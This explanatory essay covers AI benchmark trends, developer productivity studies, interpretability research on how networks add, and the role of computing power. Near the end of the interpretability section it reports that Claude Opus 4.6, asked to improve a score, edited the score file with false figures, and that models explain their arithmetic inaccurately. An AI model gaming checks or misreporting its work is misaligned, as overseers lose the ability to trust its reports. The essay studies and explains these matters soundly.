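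The size of a point and the position of zero are arbitrary, so Astra's score being 33 per cent higher than GPT-4's (167 against 125.8) doesn't mean that it is 33 per cent better. Comparing the scale with METR's gives it some meaning. Ho and colleagues found that the two agree quite well, and that a gap as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a horizon about 48 times as long. This falls between the 25 and 61 from METR's two sets of tasks, but the researchers used METR's results to work out the conversion, so it isn't independent confirmation.

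A single number also hides differences between kinds of work. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted and worse on a benchmark that involves images, which suggests that Anthropic had put more effort into code. Faulty or contaminated scores also affect the index. Because the index combines dozens of benchmarks, an error in one matters less than it would alone, but contamination could affect many at once.

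### Developers who were slower with AI

Models with better scores should improve the work of people who use them. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on those projects, and the researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed for each one. When it was, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

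The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time. With AI they took 19 per cent longer, with a 95 per cent range from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

This result conflicts with the benchmarks less than it appears to. The trial's tasks took about two hours on average, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of one hour. The horizon also compares models with people who are new to the code, whereas the programmers in the trial knew theirs very well. An expert gains little from a draft that takes as long to check as the bug would take to fix.

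METR began a follow-up in August 2025, with some of the same programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less, though the margins of error for both results included no effect. The experiment had also become hard to run, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the true saving was larger than the measured one. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considered its data weak evidence of how much.

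### More code, fewer finished products

A company can measure how much software its programmers finish instead of timing them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), summarised in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

Part of the reason may be that writing code is only one step in producing software. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 40 go on writing code and 60 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. If AI writes the code four times as fast, the 40 hours become 10 and the whole project takes 70. The team can finish about 43 per cent more projects in the same time. If reviewers also have to read more code, and worse code, the gain shrinks further.

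The missing downloads are harder to interpret. New software might need time to find users, or few people may have wanted the extra releases. People may also be writing more programs for their own use, which can be valuable even if no one else downloads them.

### Inside the AI companies

Some of the newest figures come from OpenAI, which has counted how often its agents complete real tasks for its own researchers. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the results published in November:

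| Time the task would take a person | Completed in March 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate at least doubled within the year, but it was still below 50 per cent for tasks of two to four hours. METR's readings for the best models had passed 16 hours in the spring. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, whereas a researcher's request may depend on last week's conversation or undocumented code. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google, that charts like METR's badly overstate what models can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

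He is probably right about the level, at least for research inside these companies. The rate of improvement is more doubtful. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given the models harder tasks as they got better, in which case the figures understate the improvement. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of cases when monitoring the training of a model, but in only 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

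At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of agents' work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September.

Between August and October 2026, METR investigated from inside Anthropic whether AI was speeding up AI development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants and did not hand whole projects over to them.

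In informal polls, Anthropic employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought, and because faster work by individuals doesn't speed up a whole company to the same extent. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had also misjudged their own speed, thinking that AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

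Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The estimate also relies partly on an index of automatically scorable benchmarks, and METR warned that such an index could exaggerate the real improvement.

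METR's November tests included some tasks that are much harder to score automatically. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of these tests useful. OpenAI's researchers likewise told the company that they were still better than its models at choosing which ideas to pursue, although one doubted that this would last long.

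## How far the workings of learned models are understood: the case of arithmetic

Benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds at a task, but not how it does the task. To learn how, researchers have to examine the calculations inside the network. Addition is a good test case because people already know several ways to add and can recognise one if a network uses it. Researchers now understand almost completely how one very small network adds. They understand part of how a full-size language model adds two-digit numbers, but have no detailed account of how such models do most other things.

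### Training procedure, behaviour and mechanism

Developers understand a model's training procedure very well, because they wrote it. As Trott explains in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, they know what they trained the model to do, how training adjusts the weights, and which operations turn an input into an output. At a company like OpenAI, this knowledge may be spread across many employees, but someone knows each part.

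Developers know a model's behaviour only in part, and mostly from testing it. Training a network to predict text gives it abilities that nobody set out to train, such as telling a plausible event from an implausible one. Trott notes that there are hypotheses about why this happens but no thorough account of which abilities to expect. Developers can find regularities, such as more mistakes when the numbers in a sum get longer, but these only summarise the tests so far.

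Developers know least about the mechanism, the internal steps that lead from a particular input to a particular output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that its developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out these steps. Gyges's *Do we understand how neural networks work?* points out that the field is in an odd position, because people usually reverse-engineer a machine that somebody else made and won't explain, while these researchers study machines that they or their colleagues made.

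### Addition on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. This is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, with a single layer and 512 neurons, to add modulo 113. They gave it each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

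The trained network adds by rotation. The method is easier to follow modulo 7, using a clock face with seven hours numbered 0 to 6. Each hour is a turn of w = 2π/7, or about 51 degrees. To add 3 and 5, one starts the hand at 0 and turns it by three hours, then by five more. It passes 0 and stops at 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

The network has no clock hand, so it describes each number's place on the circle by a cosine and a sine. For 3 these are −0.90 and 0.43, and for 5 they are −0.22 and −0.97. Two rules from school trigonometry then combine the turns:

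cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

With a = 3 and b = 5, the results are about 0.62 and 0.78, which is the position of 1 on the circle. The network does not simply read off that position. It gives every candidate answer c a score:

score = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of full turns. For c = 1 the angle is 7w, which is one full turn, so the right answer scores 1. The neighbouring answers, 0 and 2, are one hour away and score 0.62.

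Their scores are uncomfortably close to the winner's, and the problem gets worse with a larger modulus. Modulo 113, one hour is a turn of only about 3 degrees, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network solves this by using several circles at once, with different sizes of turn, or frequencies, and adding up the scores. Modulo 7, a second circle on which each hour is a turn of 4π/7 already helps a lot:

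| Candidate answer to 3 + 5, modulo 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with turns of 2π/7 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with turns of 4π/7 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Only the right answer scores 1 on both circles, so its lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60. The network Nanda and colleagues examined used five circles, with turns of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2 each.

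### Testing the account by damaging the network

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. This suggested that the network used circles, but a pattern in a network's activity may have nothing to do with its answers. They got stronger evidence by altering the network and measuring how its error changed. As with the spam filter, the error was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

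| Change to the network | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas based on one circle each | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the output scores except the five circles | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the neuron activity that the account says is irrelevant | 5.27 |

The last change made the network worse than guessing evenly among all 113 answers, which would produce an error of 4.73. Removing any one of the five circles from the output scores also raised the error significantly. Removing the parts that are irrelevant under the account made the network slightly better, presumably because they were adding noise. A wrong account would be very unlikely to predict both effects.

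The account also explains a sudden jump in the network's test scores. Early in training, the network got all its training sums right but did badly on sums it had not been trained on. Thousands of steps later, its results on those other sums suddenly improved to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five circles during training and found that it had changed gradually. For about the first 1,400 steps it memorised sums. Over the next 8,000 it built up the circles, while its test results stayed poor. The jump came when the memorised answers faded and stopped interfering.

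The memorised answers faded because training also shrinks every weight a little at each step, and the circles need smaller weights. Without this shrinking, or something similar, the networks never made the jump. Anyone who followed only the test results would have thought for thousands of steps that the network was learning nothing useful. Even with their account, the researchers had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

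### The one-line program

A programmer would do the same job with one line of code, such as (a + b) % 113, where % means "take the remainder". *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) defines the task in this form. Anyone who knows the notation can see that the line is right, and changing 113 to 97 adapts it to a different modulus. The network has more than 200,000 weights, and its makers would have to retrain it to change the modulus.

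A programmer would not sensibly use cosines to calculate a remainder. They suit a network because it adds and multiplies smoothly varying quantities and has no instruction for taking a remainder. Going around a circle gives the remainder automatically, because each full turn leads back to the start.

The account is also specific to certain networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task, although the paper looks for a more abstract method that they share. Some kind of circle still appears fairly often. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar waves and the same trigonometric rules in a network that does modular addition with pictures of numbers.

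Multiplication took longer to work out. When researchers looked for waves in networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number, they found a jumble of every frequency, which suggested a method that was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 5 is 3⁵, one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 7, then subtracting a full cycle of six to get 1. The answer is 3¹, or 3, which is the remainder when 10 is divided by 7. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the jumble becomes a few clear frequencies, and the network can be seen to multiply by adding exponents on a circle.

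This explanation came more than three years after the one for addition, even though the network only multiplies small numbers. But it shows that a network can look impossible to interpret only because nobody has yet found the right way to analyze it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model is much harder to study, partly because a single neuron usually does several unrelated jobs. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to work around this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

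The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One might respond to Texas and another to numbers ending in 9. For a given prompt, they trace which features activated which others on the way to the answer, then remove the weak connections and group similar features together. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method in detail.

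The imitation is imperfect. If the original model has a value of 10 at some point and the active features add up to only 8, the researchers add the missing 2 as an "error node", which keeps the calculation correct but doesn't explain the missing part. The method also copies the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, without explaining why the model attends to one word more than another.

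Because the trace describes an imitation of the model, the researchers check it by changing the model itself. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the model's Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

For the sum 36 + 59, the trace had two main paths. One estimated the answer, using features for a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and arrived at a total near 92. In the other, which handled only the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for totals ending in 5. Together, the paths give the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. The estimate can be off by a few units without causing a mistake, because 85 and 105 are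 further away.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The trace contained no such steps, and the researchers found the same features as before when they traced the longer conversation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, and that it describes carrying the 1 because explanations in its training text do. By contrast, MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could give its real reasons because it looked up the rules it had used.

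The mismatch is perhaps less strange than it looks, because people also give sincere but wrong accounts of how they reached a decision. The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. But the mismatch does mean that a developer can't find out how a model works just by asking it.

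The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. One was a list of references that included an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year of publication, and the model used this feature to predict 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does this part of the addition. It is still unknown how the list of references led the model to add.

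Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism even there. Gyges cites research that gives another account of how language models add, in which models appear to place numbers on a circle or a helix and add them by rotation, much as the small network does. A model may well combine several methods.

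### The trouble with features

The 30 million features come from a later version of the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of features from a very long dictionary, and then to rebuild the activity from that list. Sparse autoencoders attracted wide attention in 2024, when Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. When Anthropic turned that feature up to an extreme value, the model brought the bridge into its answers even when it made no sense.

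In 2024, OpenAI built a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 and ran the model on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its internal activity instead of the original. The model then performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the autoencoder's features had left out a lot that mattered to the model's answers.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on its attempts to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity, including requests worded differently from the training examples. A probe, which is a simple weighted sum much like the spam filter, did this better than sparse autoencoder features. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

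The features can still be useful, because a dictionary of them can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Researchers have also continued to work on the tracing method. Neuronpedia, an interpretability research website, describes replications and extensions by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations. But by 2025 it was no longer reasonable to expect that a big enough dictionary alone would make a language model understandable.

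### Silent arithmetic in newer models

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues presented another way to look inside Claude, called the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 sample texts so the pattern reflects the word in general and not its role in one sentence. They can then check which words' patterns are active at each layer while the model works on something else.

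Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. Before the answer appeared, the pattern of activity for 21 became the strongest, then the one for 42 a few layers later, and finally the one for 49, the same order in which a person would calculate them. Changing the activity at different depths confirmed that each number mattered at these layers. In another test, the researchers told a model to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting. The patterns for "nine" and then "seven" became active, though the model wrote only the sentence.

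The lens shows which numbers the model has reached, but not how it gets from one to the next. The model may get from 4 + 17 to 21 using one path that estimates the sum and another that computes the last digit, as the older model does, or it may do something quite different.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the patterns affect the answers by swapping one for another. In a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

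Swapping number words worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers somewhere the lens can't detect, or it may use patterns for them that don't match the ones the lens detects. The researchers could not tell which. The lens is therefore weakest on the kind of task that researchers understand best in small networks.

The lens misses some of the counting a model does. To continue a text with lines of roughly equal length, a model has to keep track of how long the current line is. No number patterns appeared while Claude did this, and swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where Claude broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line in the same text, the number patterns appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude used the length in both tasks, but the lens revealed it only when Claude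 had to state it.

The patterns that the lens finds, which the researchers call the J-space, never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions when the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents. However, its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it, and Anthropic does not know what determines which concepts enter it.

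Anthropic was studying its own models, but at least one outsider has checked the main claims. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced them on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the commentary he wrote alongside Dehaene and colleagues, he calls the evidence for a kind of working memory overwhelming. He also expects the lens to give many false alarms and miss important things, and says that basically no existing interpretability technique can reliably flag everything that matters.

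### "We know exactly what it does: it multiplies matrices"

Most of a network's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by matrices, which are grids of numbers called weights. Some people think there is nothing left to explain. Trott once submitted a paper on how language models work out the meaning of words in context, and a reviewer objected that researchers already more or less knew how such models work.

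Taken literally, the claim leaves out the attention and the simple function inside each neuron, which the network needs to do modular addition. Multiplying by one matrix after another is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, and no single matrix could do modular addition, because it can't multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b.

More importantly, the claim is just as true of a network with random weights, which gets almost every sum wrong. Whatever explains the trained network's success must be something the random one lacks, such as the circles. Knowing about the circles allowed Nanda and colleagues to predict which parts of the network they could delete. Nobody could have predicted that just by reading the full list of weights, which had been available from the start. Gyges compares the claim to saying that rivers are just water, from which we learn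 almost nothing about any particular river.

Anyone who knows the network's operations can calculate its answer to any input by running it. For modular addition, this is enough to show that the network is reliable, because a computer can check all 12,769 sums in moments. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check them all, so confidence in its answers to new ones has to come from tests on a sample or from an explanation of how the model works.

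### "Nobody fully understands large hand-written software either"

The other objection is harder to answer. Trott doesn't know exactly how a toaster works, but assumes that somebody does. That assumption can be false for a large old program, because whoever wrote some part of it may have left years ago.

The difference is clearer when something goes wrong. In hand-written code, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line, like the one in the calendar program that gave February 28 days even in leap years. The search may take weeks, but the names earlier programmers chose and the way they divided the code help even someone new to it.

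Suppose instead that a language model answers 36 + 59 with 85. Nobody wrote a line of code that adds 6 and 9. Researchers might trace the mistake to a group of features, though Lindsey and colleagues' figures suggest they would get a satisfying account for only about one prompt in four. Weakening the faulty features might also change the years the model gives in lists of references. Researchers have no complete list of the other places where the model uses those features. Programmers also reuse code, but they can usually find where by searching for it.

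The objection is right that people rarely understand a large system completely and that they use many such systems safely. But the problem is worse for learned systems than for hand-written software. People once understood the hand-written code, even if that knowledge has since been lost or scattered. Nobody starts with such knowledge of a learned system, so researchers have to produce it by experiment. This difference may narrow, because language models now write much of the new code at some companies. If no person reads a line before it goes into use, nobody may ever have known why it is there.

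### "Grown, not made", and how much anyone could understand

People often summarize this by saying that language models are "grown, not made". Developers choose the data, the architecture and the objective, but training produces the internal mechanisms, much as a gardener chooses the seeds, soil and water but does not shape each leaf. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar comparison with biology, in which evolution follows simple principles but produces very complicated organisms.

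Trott has used a version of the phrase himself but has mixed feelings about it. It conveys that people can create something without fully understanding it, but not what they fail to understand or why. It can also suggest that developers have little idea of what they are doing, though they know the training procedure in complete detail. Researchers can also read every one of a network's internal values, change any of them and run it again as often as they like, while biologists can rarely do anything comparable with a plant.

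Even with that much access, researchers may never understand language models completely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was fairly optimistic in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, but his goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027 would require much less than an account of every mechanism. Nanda, who had produced one of the most complete accounts of any network, was more pessimistic in an interview that year. He thought the field's most ambitious aim, to understand models fully, was probably dead, although more modest work could still be very useful.

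Gyges doubts that full understanding is always possible, even in principle. Explaining something usually means replacing it with something simpler. A few lines of trigonometry could explain the small network because its task has a simple structure. If a system is already as efficient as it can be, no simpler description of it exists, so the only complete explanation is the system itself.

Some of what a language model contains probably can't be reduced to a short formula, such as the huge number of separate facts it stores, like which sport Michael Jordan played. But that alone doesn't make it hard to understand. A telephone directory can't be shortened much either, and it is easy to understand because the rule for using it is simple. A model is harder to understand where thousands of parts interact and no part has a meaning of its own. Nobody knows how much of a language model is like that.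 The frequencies in modular multiplication looked like such a case because they seemed jumbled, until someone rearranged the numbers.

Partial understanding of a model can still help reviewers. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. As it entered the false figures, the lens showed the pattern for "manipulation", which could give a reviewer reason to look more closely. But the lens misses things, so the absence of that pattern would not show that the figures were genuine.

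## How much of the gain comes from bigger computers

Recent progress in AI comes partly from better computers and partly from much better methods, which researchers have found for both hand-designed programs and learned ones. The common explanation that the ideas are decades old and only the computers are new is therefore only partly right. Some of the better methods help only on big computers, so part of the gain depends on having both.

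### Which ideas are old

The basic methods behind learned systems are old. Rosenblatt's perceptron and Samuel's checkers program both date from the 1950s. Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network with many layers, dates from the 1970s and became popular in 1986. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. Suppose a small rise in the network's final total lowers the error by 0.2 times as much, and a small rise in one middle node's output raises the total by 0.5 times as much. A small rise in that node's output then lowers the error by 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 times as much. Repeating this multiplication gives the effect of every weight further back.

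Language models also depend on newer ideas, such as the transformer, which dates from 2017. Since about 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems and code that has to pass tests. Rewarding success is an old idea, but using it to make a language model work through long chains of reasoning is new. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, call these reasoning models a notable algorithmic improvement. In their data, every model that set a new record for ability after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

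We can't settle the matter by dates alone, however, because a transformer is a newer design but still a neural network trained by backpropagation, which is an older method.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for the importance of computing power comes from Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a leading researcher on reinforcement learning, based it on four observations about the history of AI:

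1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses more and more computation for search and learning.

Rich Sutton concluded that general methods that use computation are the most effective, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. During a typical research project, a researcher's computers hardly change, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to make progress. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on built-in human knowledge.

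Sutton describes a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their programs. They lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more calculation. Sutton gives similar examples from chess, Go and computer vision.

In Sutton's account, a program benefits from faster machines only if it can use them, and somebody has to invent the search or learning method that lets it. He also counts Deep Blue's hand-designed search as a success for computation, so his lesson is not simply that learned systems beat hand-designed ones.

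Chess fits Sutton's account less neatly than he suggests. Deep Blue's evaluation also contained a lot of human knowledge. Stockfish's learned evaluation eventually beat its hand-written one, as Sutton would have expected, but the hand-written one had not obviously levelled off.

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learned systems still need human ingenuity, but in different places. People still design the network and the training procedure for most problems, and they build and label the data sets. Networks for recognising images, for example, usually apply the same weights to every part of a picture, an arrangement called convolution. A network that has learned to detect a cat's ear in one corner can therefore detect it in the others. People built that in because they knew that objects can appear anywhere. Brooks thought that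 making a network learn this from scratch would require many times more computation.

He also gave an example of a failure caused by missing knowledge. A network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, but the network had not learned how the colours in a camera image relate to the real colours of objects. Collecting enough labelled pictures to teach it this would be another way for people to build in knowledge.

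Sutton had already mentioned, without objecting, that modern vision networks build in convolution. He objected to building in what people have discovered about the world, and wanted researchers to build in only methods for discovering it. The distinction is blurry but real. Convolution works for cats, traffic signs and X-rays, while a rule about the colour of stop signs works only for stop signs. Brooks is right about human labour, and his point counts against giving hardware all the credit. It is a weaker objection to Sutton's observation that the general methods usually won.

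### Computing power in five fields

Sutton and Brooks both argued from examples. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure the contribution of computing power to performance in five fields. They collected records of each system's performance and the computing power it used, going back to 1957 for chess. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so each step along the computing-power axis is a tenfold increase.

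They then calculated how much of the variation in performance the line explains. If the squared distances of the points from their average add up to 100, and their squared distances from the line add up to 12, the line explains 88 per cent.

| Field | Measure of performance | Improvement with ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
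| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error in temperature forecasts | 0.30 to 0.36°F less | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% |

Each equal step in performance takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. A chess program that gains 242 points from a tenfold increase needs a hundredfold increase to gain 484. These fields have improved steadily only because computing power has grown exponentially. The computers of the American weather agency, NOAA, became nearly a trillion times more powerful between 1956 and 2017. The average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

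Some of these results are based on very little data. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and found only five systems with usable figures for computing power. They had planned to study four oil companies but had good enough data for only one, BP. They also removed the trend over time from BP's results before calculating the 85 per cent, because easy drilling sites run out.

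### What the regression can't separate

A bigger problem is that hardware and software improved over the same years. Suppose a chess program's computing power doubles every year, which adds 40 Elo points, and its programmers' improvements add another 30. Its rating rises by 70 points a year, and a graph of rating against the logarithm of computing power is a perfect straight line. In the regression, computing power then appears to add 70 points per doubling and explain 100 per cent of the variation, although the programmers contributed 30 of every 70 points.

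Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, and their conclusion credits computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They also give two reasons to think that computing power causes improvement. First, NOAA tests new forecasting methods by letting them run for longer than a daily forecast allows, and finds that the forecasts get better. Second, organisations have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for these machines, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines made no difference. Both are good evidence that computing power helps, but neither shows how much of the improvement came from computing power and how much from better algorithms.

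In an appendix, they compared changes instead of levels, to see whether unusually large jumps in computing power came with unusually large jumps in performance. Two trends that merely rise together would not pass this test. In chess, the effect of ten times the computing power fell from 242 points to 93, and the share of variation explained fell from 88 per cent to 3. That share was 24 per cent for Go and 18 per cent for oil. For weather, the effect was statistically significant only for forecasts three days ahead. The test is harsh, because programmers may need years to take full advantage of a new machine. The chess figures also came from different amounts of data, with 82 observations in this test and 31 in the main analysis.

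The figure of 242 points is still believable as an effect of speed in chess, because more direct estimates are similar. The Deep Blue team expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, and in hippke's experiments Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from an eightfold increase. It is harder to believe that everything besides computing power explains only 12 per cent. The fitted line gives a rating of about 1,900 to a program that examines 3,000 positions a second. Stockfish 8 runs at roughly that speed on a chip from 1994, and hippke estimated its rating on that chip at about 2,850. Even if the two rating scales don't match exactly, most of that 950-point gap must come from better software. Such a gap is easy to miss in a historical record, because hardly anyone enters a tournament with a new program on an old computer.

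### New solvers on an old computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran new programs on an old computer and old programs on a new one in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. The programs solve a kind of logic puzzle called a satisfiability (SAT) problem. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the program has to find values for the letters that meet all the conditions or show that none exist. With 100 letters there are 2^100 combinations, far too many to try one by one.

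A simple solver guesses a value, works out what follows from it, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Solvers from the late 1990s onwards also record the cause of each contradiction. Suppose a solver has made a dozen guesses and finds that C would have to be both true and false, but only because A and B are both true. It adds a new condition, "A and B are not both true", and never tries that pair again. If the puzzle has 20 other letters, this rules out 2^20 combinations, or about a million. Researchers call the technique clause learning. Despite the name, these solvers are hand-designed programs with no trained weights.

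The test used 200 puzzles, with a limit of 15 minutes for each. The old computer had a Pentium III chip from 1999, and the new one was from 2019. Both ran modern operating systems, and the researchers gave every solver the same amount of memory.

| Solver | Puzzles solved on the 1999 computer | Puzzles solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
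| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved slightly more puzzles on average than the old solvers on the new one, 94 against 80. If a puzzle counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers solved it, the teams tied at 124. Two decades of work on hand-designed methods therefore helped at least as much as two decades of faster hardware.

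The averages also show why it is hard to divide the credit between computers and solvers. The old solvers on the old computer solved 53 puzzles. Changing only the computer added 27 and changing only the solvers added 41, gains that sum to 68. Changing both added 138, for a total of 191. About half of the improvement therefore appeared only when both changed, and there is no fair way to assign that half to either one.

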